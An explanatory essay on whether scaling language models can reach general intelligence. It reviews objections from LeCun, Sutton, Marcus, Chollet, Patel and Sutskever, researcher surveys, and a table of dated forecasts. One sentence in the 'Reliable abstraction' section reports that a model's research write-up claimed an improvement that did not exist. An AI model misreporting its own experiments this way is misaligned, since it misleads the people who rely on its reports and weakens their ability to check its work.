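Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for more than a decade, argues that text contains too little information about the world. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, assuming the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That is around 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time.

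Counting bytes exaggerates the difference between visual data and text. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while text is a condensed account of what people found worth recording. People who are blind from birth receive no visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Even if LeCun is right about text, pretraining may not have reached its limit, because developers can also train models on images and video.

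If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Before the end of that year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object. One right answer doesn't prove that a model understands physics, but LeCun had chosen this example to show what text couldn't teach.

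In talks from 2023 LeCun added a mathematical objection. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer irreversibly off course. For an answer of *n* tokens,

chance of a correct answer = (1 − *e*)^*n*

By LeCun's formula, a model with an error rate of 0.1% per token has a 37% chance of getting a 1,000-token answer right, and almost no chance with a 20,000-token answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens for a typical problem in a hard mathematics competition and gets about nine in ten right. For the formula to fit that result, the model would have to make only about one error per 200,000 tokens. More plausibly, it makes many mistakes and then corrects them, which the formula doesn't allow for. Reinforcement learning encourages this kind of correction, so LeCun's objection applies better to the models of 2023 than to language models in general.

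Sutton's version of the objection is harder to answer. He told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. When events turn out differently from what the model wrote, its parameters don't change, so in his view it had no real expectation. Patel pointed out that a reasoning model often changes course partway through a problem when an approach fails.

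GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 favor Patel's view. A system that could only repeat what people say would struggle to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things, let alone in fewer moves than a typical player. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, far simpler than Sutton's "big world", which is always too complex for any mind to model completely.

### Reliable abstraction

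Gary Marcus and François Chollet have argued that language models learn patterns without reliably grasping the rules behind them. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbolic reasoning alongside neural networks. Chollet says that a language model stores a vast number of small routines from its training text and retrieves the one that fits, so it can look very clever on familiar problems but fail on an easy, unfamiliar puzzle. In June 2024 he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

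The evidence on plain pretraining supports Chollet, since years of bigger training runs barely raised scores on his puzzles. When o3 did well on them, Chollet accepted that it was a real breakthrough. He explained that o3 searches through possible lines of reasoning, which an ordinary language model doesn't do. Marcus has made a similar point about models that write and run their own code, since the code is a symbolic tool.

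o3 is the same kind of network as its predecessors, with more training and more time to answer, so it seems odd to count its success against language models. It would also be odd to credit scale alone, because making the older models bigger had barely helped. Marcus and Chollet look right in their criticism of pretraining, but they were too pessimistic about what researchers could do with a pretrained network.

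Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5's write-up reported an improvement that didn't exist. The model can prove deep theorems but can still mislead people about its own experiments, so greater capability alone has not made it dependable.

### Learning that lasts

Another objection, whose best-known advocate is Patel, is that language models don't learn on the job as people do. An employee becomes useful over months of small corrections, but a language model starts every job as a newcomer. In an essay of June 2025, Patel compared the way people improve a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes are. Patel still thinks language models may well be the right place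 to start.

In the 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, explains why developers can't simply let a model's parameters keep changing after release. If a model adjusts all its parameters to learn from one new example, it damages what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The company behind the programming tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its autocomplete model on all of it together. That improves the model for users on average but doesn't let one user teach it something specific.

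Sutton considers the problem "totally curable". He would give each parameter its own learning rate, so that most hardly change when a new example arrives, and keep adding new units with random values, so that the network always has spare capacity to learn. Javed thinks a developer would have to train a model this way from the beginning, because the model has to learn how to learn as well as what to know. Neither has yet shown that the method works in a large language model.

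The usual reply to Patel is that a model can keep notes, or read a very long record of its past work, without changing its parameters. This helps a lot within a single project, as the effect of OpenAI's memory software on Astra's game scores shows. It isn't clear that notes can replace years of experience, since an experienced surgeon couldn't pass on their skill by handing over a diary.

Scale could still help. Branwen predicted in 2022 that lasting learning would "just happen" in large models whose developers kept training them after release, and later added that research continued to support this but that companies weren't doing such training. If bigger networks forget less, size would be part of the solution. For now, though, recent progress has done least to address this objection.

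### Has an age of research replaced the age of scaling?

Sutskever was one of the people most responsible for the industry's faith in scale, so his change of emphasis drew much attention. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to invest, since they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model. But data is finite, and pretraining runs are already huge. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything and thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

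Sutskever's main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first student, but more extreme. Sutskever suspected that companies make this worse by choosing reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. That would explain how a model can excel at hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

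Sutskever's views had changed less than the headlines suggested. In 2023 he had told Patel that the data would eventually run out and that "this exact paradigm" was probably not the form AGI would take. Two days after its report on the 2025 interview, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, would benefit if ideas matter more than chips, because it has raised $3 billion but has less computing power than the largest AI companies.

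Progress didn't slow down afterward. *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) describes the models released around the time of the interview as an inflection point, after which many harder programming problems became solvable. From early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast as before, so anyone who took Sutskever to mean that pretraining was finished was wrong.

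Sutskever may have been right about the cause of that progress. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, as one would expect in an age of research with big computers. Sutskever's claim about generalization is harder to judge. Astra needed few moves to learn new games, but models still do much worse at tasks that call for judgment than at tasks with checkable answers, as his story of the two students would predict.

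### What researchers think

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in the field, about two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence.

The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers were sceptical, but it is less informative about whether they were right. Respondents may have taken "current AI approaches" to mean pretraining alone or to include the reasoning models that had just appeared. Few academics have trained a model near the frontier. People at the leading companies have, but they have a financial reason to be optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research,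 takes roughly the opposite view to most respondents.

Researchers' opinions have also been unstable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date was 2060. Forecasts that shift by 13 years in one year aren't a firm basis for rejecting anything. The AAAI survey also predates nearly all the results that now matter most.

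### How the forecasts have fared

Dated forecasts are a better test than opinions, provided that the same rule applies to both sides. In the table, a forecast is right or wrong according to its plain wording, and a forecast whose date hasn't arrived counts for neither side.

| Forecast | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Branwen, 2020: a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million to train | About right. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion and cost $63 million in chip time, though Altman put the full cost above $100 million |
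| Branwen, 2020: GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race | Wrong |
| nost, 2021: larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and little would come of their abstract reasoning | Wrong, though nost had partly withdrawn the essay's claims by the time it appeared |
| LeCun, 2022: no model could learn from text that an object moves with its table | Wrong within a year |
| Branwen, 2022: no dense model would exceed the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM | Right for models of published size |
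| Branwen, 2022: large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong. Branwen calls this his most important mistake |
| Sutskever, 2023: better models and special training would greatly improve multi-step reasoning | Right |
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI would be smarter than the smartest person within two years | Wrong, except in narrow areas |
| Marcus, 2022: AI wouldn't manage three of five tasks by 2029, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not due |
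| Patel, 2025: an even chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish | Not due |

This selection is too small for a tally of right and wrong predictions to mean much, but the kinds of mistake are more interesting. The sceptics did worst when they named something language models would never do, because researchers kept finding ways to train models to do it. The optimists forecast costs and general trends well, but did worst when they predicted the date a machine would outperform people at everything.

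Some of the best-known claims can't be tested. In *AI hype*, Narayanan and Kapoor subtitle their 2024 essay "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They give no date, so no result could prove them wrong. The strong scaling hypothesis is also untestable, because a supporter can answer any failure by saying that the model wasn't big enough. Sutskever's doubt about a hundredfold increase is closer to testable, but he meant an increase over the runs of 2025, which were already much larger than GPT-4's. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has yet used even a hundred times GPT-4's compute.
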